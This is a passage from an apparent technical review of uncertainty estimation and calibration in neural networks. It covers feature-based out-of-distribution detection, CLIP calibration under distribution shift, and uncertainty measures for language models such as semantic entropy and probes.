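Postels and colleagues tested whether these methods also help on corrupted images of familiar classes. They call this test calibration, but it measures whether wrong predictions got higher uncertainty than correct ones, not whether stated probabilities matched observed frequencies. The first three columns of the table give scores for detecting house numbers after training on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the probability that a wrong prediction on corrupted CIFAR-10 images ranks as more uncertain than a correct one.

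| Method | Mukhoti and colleagues, Wide-ResNet | Mukhoti and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Postels and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Ranking of mistakes, Postels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.938 | – | 0.782 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.843 | 0.773 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.833 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.948 | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| DCU | – | – | 0.992 | 0.794 |
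| Deep ensemble | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.850 |

DCU gives the clearest support for the criticism. Like DDU, it fits Gaussians to features, but it trains the network partly by contrastive learning, in which the network must recognise altered copies of the same image among copies of others. DCU was nearly perfect at detecting house numbers but barely better than softmax entropy at detecting its own mistakes. DDU gives less clear support because it did poorly at both tasks in Postels and colleagues' runs. They report a detection score of 0.663 for DDU, while Mukhoti and colleagues report 0.948 for the same architecture. The gap is so large that some difference in training or implementation must matter a great deal.

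A likely reason for the gap between the two tasks is that features contain information unrelated to whether a prediction is right. A cat in an odd pose may have unusual features but still be obviously a cat. An image that is typical in most respects may lie close to the boundary between two classes. SNGP takes the class boundary into account because it computes uncertainty from its predicted probabilities.

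The differences were larger in a simulated driving task, where networks labelled every pixel as the time of day and the amount of rain changed. DDU scored 0.467 at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones, which is worse than chance. SNGP scored 0.853 and softmax entropy 0.854, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy.

Stronger regularisation didn't reliably help either. On rotated MNIST digits, DUQ got worse at ranking its mistakes as the gradient penalty increased, with a correlation of −0.83. The suspected cause is pixel distance.

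### Does large-scale pretraining prevent collapse?

In 2021 Mukhoti and colleagues expected features to improve as training sets grew, which would favour simple density methods. DCU's detection scores are consistent with this, since recognising individual images requires details that predicting class labels doesn't. But DCU also used more augmentation and a longer training schedule, so its features may not fully explain the scores.

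Research from 2025 and 2026 supports a limited version of the idea. Pretrained features start out more varied, but fine-tuning can undo this. Simple distance scores work mainly on inputs very different from the training data. This research does not establish whether a larger D or P in pretraining reduces collapse by itself.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) studies classifiers trained on a single type of image. If every training image is a chest X-ray, for example, the features that distinguish X-rays from photographs don't help predict the diagnosis, so training can discard them. The network may then treat a photograph of a dog as a familiar X-ray. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on one type of image still accepted 38.9% of images from other domains as familiar, at a threshold that accepted 95% of images from its own domain.

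*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a related loss of dimensions. It builds on the finding that a classifier's features for each class tend to converge on the class average as training continues, an effect called neural collapse. The averages for C classes span only C − 1 dimensions, so with two classes they lie on a line. An input that differs from the training data in some other direction may then be hard to recognise as unfamiliar. The study reports that training on a single domain causes a particularly severe loss of dimensions.

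Using a pretrained model without fine-tuning avoids this damage. *Domain Feature Collapse* argues that models such as CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, keep information about domains when used this way. But it also cites evidence that pretrained models fail to detect new classes within a domain very different from their pretraining data. For example, a model pretrained on web photographs could easily separate X-rays from dogs and still give X-rays of an unfamiliar lung disease nearly the same features as those of a familiar one.

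Distance scores have a similar weakness. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examines methods such as measuring an input's distance to the nearest training features. These methods easily detect inputs that are very different from the training data, but can give unfamiliar inputs that resemble it the same scores as familiar ones. The study attributes this to extreme features in the training data, which presumably extend the region that counts as familiar. A distance score on pretrained features may therefore be enough to detect the dog but not the new disease.

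Features can also collapse without harming detection. *When to Trust a PFN* tested two pretrained models for tables of data, TabPFN and TabICL, on batches with a growing share of unfamiliar rows. It measured how closely the features of a batch clustered and how similar they were to those of familiar rows. Detection improved as collapse increased by these measures. Unfamiliar inputs that share one location in feature space are still easy to detect if that location is far from the familiar inputs. But a batch is easier to flag when more of its rows are unfamiliar, so the collapse may not have caused the improvement.

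## Calibration of large vision and image-text models when inputs change

A distance score ranks inputs by how unusual they are, but it doesn't give the chance that a prediction is wrong. A classifier's confidence should give the chance that its prediction is right, and calibration measures how closely that confidence matches its actual accuracy. As vision models have grown, calibration has sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, depending on the training data, the fine-tuning and how much the test images differ from the training images.

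### From overconfident networks to better-calibrated ones

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that large image classifiers were miscalibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites several studies in which deeper networks were more overconfident than shallower ones.

One possible explanation for overconfidence is the log loss. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by scaling up its raw scores. With two classes, if the correct class's score is 2 higher than the other's, its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127 nats. Doubling the gap to 4 raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.018 nats. Accuracy doesn't improve because the predicted class is the same, but the network also becomes more confident on new images, including those it gets wrong.

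Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended, reverses the stretching by dividing the network's logits by a constant, T. The value of T is the one that minimizes log loss on labelled images the network did not train on. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

Four years later Minderer and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer architectures, such as vision transformers, were better calibrated than older ones and that their calibration worsened less on shifted images. The effect of size depended on the model family and the shift. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) points out that architectures, training methods and test datasets had changed since 2017, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

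### How CLIP turns similarities into probabilities

Minderer and colleagues also reported good calibration for CLIP, which consists of two networks, one for images and one for captions. Each turns its input into a list of numbers. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP computes the cosine similarity s between the photograph and each caption. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the classes. As Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, set it out, the probability of class k is

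p(k) = exp(s(k)/τ) / Σ exp(s(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all classes j and τ is a temperature that CLIP learns during training. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so without a small τ the probabilities would be nearly equal. The table shows this for invented similarities. The last row adds temperature scaling, which here has the same effect as doubling τ.

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
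| Similarity to the photograph | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Probability with τ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Probability with τ = 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Probability with τ = 0.01 and T = 2 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

If CLIP is right about 79% of the time when its confidence is 0.95, then setting T = 2 corrects its confidence on such images. The learned τ suits matching captions to images in the training data, but it may not suit a particular set of classes.

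### Zero-shot CLIP on shifted images

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot and 32 fine-tuned CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. They tested every model on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it, including sketches, artistic renditions, video frames, objects in unusual positions and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

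Zero-shot CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the ImageNet classifiers. The earlier favourable result came mainly from models trained on WIT, the original CLIP dataset. Models trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions, formed a separate cluster, and those trained on its 80-million-image subset were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers. Models with similar accuracy differed in calibration if they were trained on different LAION subsets.

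*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* extended the study to 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned models. The table gives some of its results for two sizes of image network, averaged over several test sets, most of them shifted. LAION-400M and LAION-2B contain about 400 million and 2 billion images, and DFN-2B is a filtered collection similar in size to LAION-2B. The researchers chose T using ordinary ImageNet photographs.

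| Training data | Image network | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Smaller (ViT-B/16) | 61% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LAION-400M | Larger (ViT-L/14) | 68% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| LAION-2B | Smaller | 64% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LAION-2B | Larger | 72% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| DFN-2B | Smaller | 70% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| DFN-2B | Larger | 78% | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The larger network was worse calibrated than the smaller one when trained on 400 million images, but better calibrated when trained on 2 billion. The fivefold increase in data improved calibration only for the larger network. Each row covers only one model, so these differences could partly reflect other training choices, but they don't support a simple rule that more parameters or more data improves calibration. Temperature scaling removed most of the differences.

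Temperature scaling usually works poorly on shifted images, as Ovadia and colleagues found, but it worked much better for CLIP. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) used half of ImageNet's validation photographs to fit the temperature for 35 image-text models and a set of ImageNet classifiers. They then tested the models on the other half, on sketches and on artistic renditions. The average calibration error fell to 0.05 for the image-text models but rose to 0.15 for the ImageNet classifiers.

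A plausible reason is that ImageNet photographs resemble an ImageNet classifier's training data much more closely than sketches do, so a T that suits the photographs doesn't suit the sketches. Zero-shot CLIP hasn't been fine-tuned on either, so its confidence may be off by a similar amount on both.

The choice of calibration images mattered little. The error stopped falling after 40 to 50 images, even on tasks with 345 or 1,000 classes, where most classes had no example among those images. Choosing T on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 also improved calibration on ImageNet sketches. When Tu and colleagues used images from a text-to-image generator, the average error on four groups of sketches fell from 0.17 to 0.07. A single value of T can correct these models because most of their calibration error comes from being generally too confident or not confident enough.

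But temperature scaling helps some models little. ViTamin-L, another image-text model in the extended study, had an accuracy of 79%, and temperature scaling reduced its calibration error only from 0.21 to 0.17.

### Why fine-tuning makes calibration worse

The extended CLIP study reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy but also raised calibration error on every test set. The first study reports that the error fell, yet calls the result a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, so the direction it gives is probably a mistake.

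Adaptation methods that need less compute have a similar effect. Prompt learning and adapters both keep CLIP's weights fixed. Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with trainable numbers, while adapters add a small trainable component that changes the image or text features. Murugesan and colleagues adapted CLIP with 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class and tested it on four shifted datasets. In the table, CoOp is a prompt-learning method, and TaskRes and CLIP-Adapter are adapters.

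| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error after range correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.2% | 0.048 | – |
| CoOp | 58.4% | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| TaskRes | 58.0% | 0.075 | 0.062 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 50.6% | 0.078 | 0.044 |

Murugesan and colleagues attribute the rise in calibration error in adapted models to the range of the raw scores, the gap between the highest and lowest. Other researchers had attributed it to the norm, the length of the scores taken as a vector. Adding 10 to every score increases the norm when the scores are positive, but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling every score doubles the range and raises confidence. In the adapted models, the norm fell while the range and the calibration error both rose.

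Their simplest correction shrinks the range of scores for each image back to the range zero-shot CLIP gives. In the dog example, dividing the similarities by 0.01 gives raw scores of 28, 25 and 22, a range of 6. Suppose an adapter changes them to 30, 24 and 18, which doubles the range to 12 and raises the confidence to 0.998. Halving the gaps between scores restores the range of 6 and the confidence of 0.95 without changing the predicted class.

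Confidence depends mostly on the gaps between the top few classes, so the range is only part of the explanation. Scores of 28, 27 and 22 also have a range of 6, but give a confidence of only 0.73. The correction also relies on zero-shot CLIP having a suitable range. Halving that range again for a smaller CLIP model adapted with CoOp raised the error from 0.078 to 0.244.

Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt for each new image to make the prediction more certain, without using labels. Across 11 datasets, this raised accuracy from 56.0% to 58.0%, but it also raised calibration error from 0.050 to 0.113. Calibration error rose because the training objective rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right.

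Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, use the original model in a different way. For each image, their method:

1. computes the average absolute difference z between the class similarities of the original and fine-tuned models;
2. converts it into a factor, 1.1 · exp(−15z);
3. multiplies the fine-tuned model's raw scores by that factor.

A difference of about 0.006 leaves the scores unchanged. If z is 0.02, the factor is 0.81, which would lower a confidence of 0.95 in the dog example to 0.91. The motivation comes from a model trained to classify photographs of cars. After its accuracy levelled off, its scores kept moving away from the original model's and its calibration error rose.

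On classes left out of fine-tuning, the version that also squares any factor below 0.9 or above 1 lowered the average error across five prompt-learning methods and 11 datasets from 0.053 to 0.042. The basic version lowered it only to 0.049 and made one of the five methods worse.

The difference z measures disagreement between the original model and its fine-tuned copy, so it can show that fine-tuning has changed a prediction a great deal. If the original model was confidently wrong about an image and fine-tuning barely changed its scores, z is close to zero and the method slightly raises the confidence.

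### Underconfidence in newer models

Vision models are no longer consistently overconfident on familiar images. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. On ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and a calibration error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

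When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images, the older models' calibration error rose with severity, as usual, while the newer models' error fell. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, calibration error dropped by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

Much of this apparent robustness comes from two errors cancelling. Suppose a model is underconfident, with 86% accuracy and an average confidence of 77%. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 69%, its calibration improves because the smaller fall in confidence offsets most of the initial underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues give the same explanation, but add that the newer models' confidence also drifted less relative to their accuracy.

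Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence that helped offset overconfidence on corrupted images. On the two most severe levels of corruption, it raised EVA's calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034. The same effect may explain why temperature scaling worsened the calibration of the ImageNet classifiers in the CLIP comparison, since some of them had similar training.

The six models differ in architecture, pretraining and regularisation, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the underconfidence. The benefits of newer designs didn't carry over to four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

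Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found no such protection in satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 image encoders, including two versions of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model. They kept each encoder's weights frozen and trained a small classifier on its features. On two datasets of clean colour images, average calibration error was 0.023 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.024 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under simulated cloud at the third level of severity, it rose to 0.44 and 0.25, respectively.

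The specialised encoders' features changed less when clouds covered the scene, yet lost just as much information about the label. A cloudy image could therefore have features close to those of a clear one, much as in feature collapse, and the classifier would stay confident. At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models were so confident that a rule for rejecting uncertain predictions rejected almost none. Neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles fixed this overconfidence. A Gaussian process on the features roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

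### Calibrated on average, ignorant about particular images

Suppose a classifier gives its top choice a probability of 0.7 on every image in a test set that is half photographs and half sketches. If it correctly classifies 95% of the photographs and 45% of the sketches, its overall accuracy is 70% and its calibration error is zero, even though it is much too confident on the sketches and not confident enough on the photographs.

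Temperature scaling can't correct this kind of ignorance. Scaling by a fixed T gives two images the same probabilities only if their probabilities were already the same. It can therefore improve calibration, but it doesn't change the part of the classifier's reducible loss that comes from missed information.

Low calibration error is therefore weak evidence of low epistemic uncertainty, because a well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. In the extended CLIP study, a small model trained on unfiltered web images had a calibration error of 0.06 and an accuracy of 43%. A model with the same architecture trained on DFN-2B had twice the calibration error but an accuracy of 70%.

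## Why low predictive entropy is not a precise belief

A classifier can be well calibrated on average and still be ignorant about a particular image. The same gap can open when a language model gives one answer a probability of 97%. The predictive entropy is low, so it is tempting to conclude that the model has a precise, well-supported belief. That conclusion relies on three assumptions:

1. The 97% is about the content of the answer, and not about its wording or a habit from fine-tuning.
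2. Because the output is one exact number, the state behind it is equally exact.
3. A probability close to 1 has a lot of evidence behind it.

### Extreme, exact and well supported

A coin example shows that low predictive entropy and a precise belief are different properties. Each belief in the table is a Beta distribution over the coin's probability of heads. Each observed head adds 1 to the first number in the brackets, and each observed tail adds 1 to the second.

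| Belief | Predictive entropy (nats) | Probability of heads | After one head | After one tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Beta(500, 500) | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 |
| Beta(0.97, 0.03) | 0.135 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.485 |
| Beta(970, 30) | 0.135 | 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.969 |

The third belief might belong to someone who suspects that the coin has two identical faces, probably both heads. Seeing one tail cuts this person's probability of heads from 0.97 to 0.485 but barely changes the fourth belief. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the term "resilience" for a belief's stability under new information. Predictive entropy doesn't measure resilience, since beliefs with the same entropy can differ greatly in how resilient they are.

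The philosopher James Joyce argued that a belief tends to be resilient when it rests on a lot of evidence. John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its weight, which Joyce distinguishes from its balance, or how strongly it favours one side. A thousand coin tosses split evenly between heads and tails have a lot of weight but favour neither side. A resilient belief isn't necessarily well supported, though, because a stubborn person could start with Beta(500, 500) before seeing any tosses.

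According to *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments*, Keynes assumed that every relevant piece of evidence adds weight to an argument, but Jochen Runde objects that new evidence can reveal how limited our evidence is. For example, we might learn that half the recorded tosses came from a different coin.

All four beliefs in the table give sharp credences. As an example of an imprecise credence, suppose a record of 1,000 tosses shows 300 heads, 300 tails and 400 illegible entries. If we know nothing about why those entries are illegible, we can say only that the share of heads was between 0.3 and 0.7. This range is based on 600 legible tosses, whereas Beta(1, 1) gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5 without any tosses.

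### What a single output leaves open

Like any single classifier, a language model outputs a single probability, even if a range from 0.90 to 0.99 would better summarise what it has learned. The network is designed to do this, so the exact output isn't evidence of whether the state behind it is precise or imprecise.

The output doesn't show how large the reducible loss is either, as *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves. Any probabilities a model gives might be exactly right, in which case its reducible loss is zero. But the answer to which it gives the lowest probability might be the only correct one. With ten possible answers, that probability is at most 0.1, so the reducible loss would be at least 2.3 nats. No formula that uses only the model's output can distinguish these cases.

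Entropy over tokens also depends on wording as well as content. A model asked for the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", so the first token has high entropy even if every version names the same city. Low entropy can also reflect wording alone. If every reply in the fine-tuning data opens with "Certainly", the model will give that word a probability near 1 even if it can't answer the question.

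### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remove much of the effect of wording by measuring entropy over meanings:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question from one model.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if another language model judges that each implies the other, given the question.
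3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the sums so that they total 1, and compute their entropy.

If a model's probabilities aren't available, semantic entropy can be estimated from the share of answers with each meaning. Suppose ten answers all name Paris, each worded differently. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30 nats, while semantic entropy is zero. If seven answers name one city and three name another, semantic entropy is 0.61 nats.

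The method is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct protein mutation and sometimes a different one.

Semantic entropy was tested on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of questions that included trivia, biomedicine and school mathematics. Each method's score is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a random correct one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Its score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, so errors were about as easy to detect in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

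Grouping answers by meaning can fail. One model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged a correct answer. Ten samples can also miss real uncertainty. An answer with a probability of 0.9 will appear in all ten samples 35% of the time, giving a semantic entropy of zero.

Fine-tuning may also affect how informative semantic entropy is. On trivia questions, Tomov and colleagues measured how well it ranked a model's errors by size, with 0.5 as chance. The score was lower for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B (0.76 against 0.91 for the original) and Qwen 2.5 14B (0.73 against 0.87), but slightly higher for Llama 3.1 8B (0.84 against 0.80). The lower scores fit the idea that fine-tuning can make answers more uniform without adding knowledge, but the comparison doesn't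 test this directly.

### Confident and consistent errors

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which all five samples are wrong in the same way. But missing knowledge can also make answers vary, as it probably did for sotorasib, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that semantic entropy captures only the randomness of generation and not missing knowledge.

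*Position*, a 2026 paper, argues that most current uncertainty methods for language models are just unsupervised clustering, which measures whether answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. This is a fair description of how semantic entropy is calculated. But consistency can be evidence of correctness if the model rarely repeats the same wrong answer.

Tomov and colleagues work out how strong that evidence is for questions with one right answer. The reducible loss on such a question is the negative log of the probability the model gives the right answer, so high entropy guarantees a substantial loss. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.4, the loss is at least 0.92 nats.

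Low entropy doesn't guarantee that an individual answer is correct, but the model's average loss limits how often it can be confidently wrong. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 nats and the model assigns at least 97% probability to one answer on half the questions. Each confident error has a loss of at least 3.51 nats, so at most about 17% of the confident answers can be wrong. Trust in a 97% answer should therefore be based on the model's record on similar questions, which has to be measured separately.

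### Questions with several answers

When a question has several right answers, high entropy no longer implies a large error. For example, Elsa and Anna are both correct answers to "Name a princess in the film *Frozen*." To measure the error on such questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true probabilities from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. They counted 188 appearances for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

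The table gives the range of scores across three models, each in an original and an instruction-tuned version. A score is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by the model's reducible loss. TriviaQA questions have one right answer, while MAQA and AmbigQA questions can have several. Linear probes and iterative prompting are explained below.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
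|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random. That fits most of the MAQA scores, but the AmbigQA scores still show a weak signal. Many of the methods did worse than chance on the questions whose true answers were most evenly spread, because a model that strongly favours one answer to such a question is far from the true distribution.

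Wikipedia frequencies are a questionable standard for this kind of question. A model that always outputs "Elsa" has a large reducible loss by this measure, even though its answer is always right. The experiment tests how well a method detects departures from the frequencies in text, not wrong answers.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) judged answers as right or wrong instead. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single correct answer. Another question, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," had several correct answers, any of which would do. The third left out a necessary detail, so the right response was to ask for clarification.

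They tested 16 methods on five models. The table gives average scores for three of the methods. A score of 1 means that discarding the most uncertain answers first removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 means that it works no better than discarding answers at random.

| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
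| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse when questions had several valid answers or left out a detail, but for opposite reasons. If four answers are equally good, a model that has learned all of them may give each a probability of 0.25, so a correct reply looks like a guess. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) makes the same criticism of semantic entropy. When a detail was missing, the models almost never asked for it. They usually chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

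None of the five models was a reasoning model, and the most capable was GPT-4.1, so newer systems may ask for clarification more often. Detecting ambiguity separately can also help predict when a model is wrong. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding information about ambiguity improved these predictions for every model and dataset tested, although some of the methods need training questions labeled for ambiguity.

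### Predicting where a larger model would be confident

A network's activations, the numbers computed in its internal layers, may contain information that its output does not. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for signs of missing knowledge in the activations. A small model might be equally uncertain about how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, and "Vänern is", which has many.

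Without the true probabilities, Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute:

1. Find tokens for which the small model's entropy falls in a narrow range, such as 2 to 3 bits.
2. Label a token knowable if the larger model's entropy is near zero, and unknowable if it falls in the same range as the small model's.
3. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict this label from the small model's activations alone.

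For LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe gave a randomly chosen knowable token a higher score than a randomly chosen unknowable one 94% of the time on new Wikipedia articles. The small model's entropy reached only 54%, partly because the researchers had restricted it to a narrow range. The probe reached 82% on computer code and 88% on a question-and-answer forum, so it wasn't relying only on patterns specific to Wikipedia.

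These tests left out tokens for which the larger model's entropy was between the two groups. When a related test with the 65-billion-parameter model included them, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The labels also depend on what the larger model has learned. If both models lack a fact, the token counts as unknowable, and if the larger model is confidently wrong, the token counts as knowable. A developer's largest model has no larger one to supply the labels.

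The linear probes of Tomov and colleagues did much worse on ambiguous questions, but they had a different task, which was to predict how far the model's answers were from Wikipedia frequencies. A probe might detect that a sentence calls for a specific name without being able to estimate how wrong the model's probabilities for that name are.

### Repeating an answer in the prompt

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model and resembles the extra coin toss. They take one of the small model's likely next tokens, append it to the prompt, add a marker for the start of a new document, and repeat the original prompt. They do this for each likely token and record the lowest entropy. If the model lacks a fact, it should predict the suggested token and become more certain. If many continuations are valid, one example should change the entropy little.

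A small transformer was trained on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and others with answers redrawn at random each time. One bit in each question showed which kind it was. The network adopted suggested answers to questions with fixed answers, whether or not the suggestions were correct, and ignored suggestions for questions with random answers.

Results on real text were mixed. When the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA supplied the labels, the test scored 0.71 on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.56 for the smaller model's original entropy. On Pythia models, the test scored about 0.54, close to chance. Without a marker between documents, one LLaMA score fell from 0.68 to 0.56.

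Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to whole answers. It puts a sampled answer into the prompt, asks the question again and measures how much the new answer depends on the first. Suppose the model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If mentioning either answer leaves both at 0.5, the mutual information between the first and second answers is zero. If mentioning either answer raises its probability to 0.9, the mutual information is 0.368 nats. Unlike in the method that predicts pairs of labels, the model generates both answers and has had no special training on pairs.

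Tomov and colleagues found that iterative prompting did about as well as semantic entropy, even on the ambiguous questions the prompting method was designed for. They argue that iterative prompting relies on unrealistic assumptions about how language models respond to misleading information in a prompt.

A model may repeat an answer hinted at in its prompt because fine-tuning rewarded it for agreeing with users, or because repetition is common in its training text. Its sensitivity to the hint is therefore only indirect evidence of how much training data supports its original answer. Testing a model with hints can also miss consistent errors, because a misconception learned from thousands of documents may be as resistant to a hint as a fact.

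## Whether large language models behave like sharp believers

Adding a suggested answer to a prompt can change a language model's probabilities. New information changes a person's credences too, so this alone doesn't rule out that the model has sharp ones. To make the idea testable, say that a model acts as a sharp believer if its probabilities

- stay the same across different wordings of one question;
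- obey the rules of probability across related questions;
- change with evidence in the way those rules require;
- serve as single numbers in choices, such as whether to accept a bet.

Calibration isn't on the list because a person can be exactly 90% sure of something false. But several numbers from a model could count as its confidence, and calibration helps show which of them carry information about whether an answer is right.

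### Three ways to read a model's confidence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three ways to estimate a model's confidence in a claim, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, ask it 100 times who directed the film and count how often it says Fincher, or ask whether Fincher directed it and look up the probability of "Yes" as the next token. A model with one sharp credence should give roughly the same number each way.

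Token probabilities alone are compatible with several values for a model's confidence in a claim. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, other words for yes 0.15, "No" and its equivalents 0.10, and "probably" 0.12. The model's confidence is 0.50 if only "Yes" counts, 0.65 if every word for yes counts, and 0.87 if we divide the probability of the yes words by the combined probability of the yes and no words. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last one ignores "probably", which also expresses a view about the claim, and they see no obvious way to combine its probability with the others.

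Counting answers has a different problem, which is that the counts depend on the sampling temperature. A model that answers "Yes" 70% of the time at temperature 1 would answer "Yes" 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. Early work on calibration, including Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), looked at multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that early studies found base models typically well calibrated, that calibration could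 improve with size, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback often made it worse.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the question to free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, much as in semantic entropy, and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using factual questions and mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale.

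The log loss gives a reason to expect calibration. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60%. Lowering the probability of its favourite answer to 0.6 would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats per question, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. To make the adjustment, however, the network has to change the probabilities of its first word according to how likely it is to end up at each answer.

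This should be hard when the model reaches its answer only after a long chain of reasoning. As expected, base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were poorly calibrated, and usually underconfident. If 35 of 50 chains end in the same answer, the measured confidence is 0.70, yet answers with that much agreement may be right almost every time. The frequency describes how reliable a single chain is, rather than how likely the most common answer is to be right.

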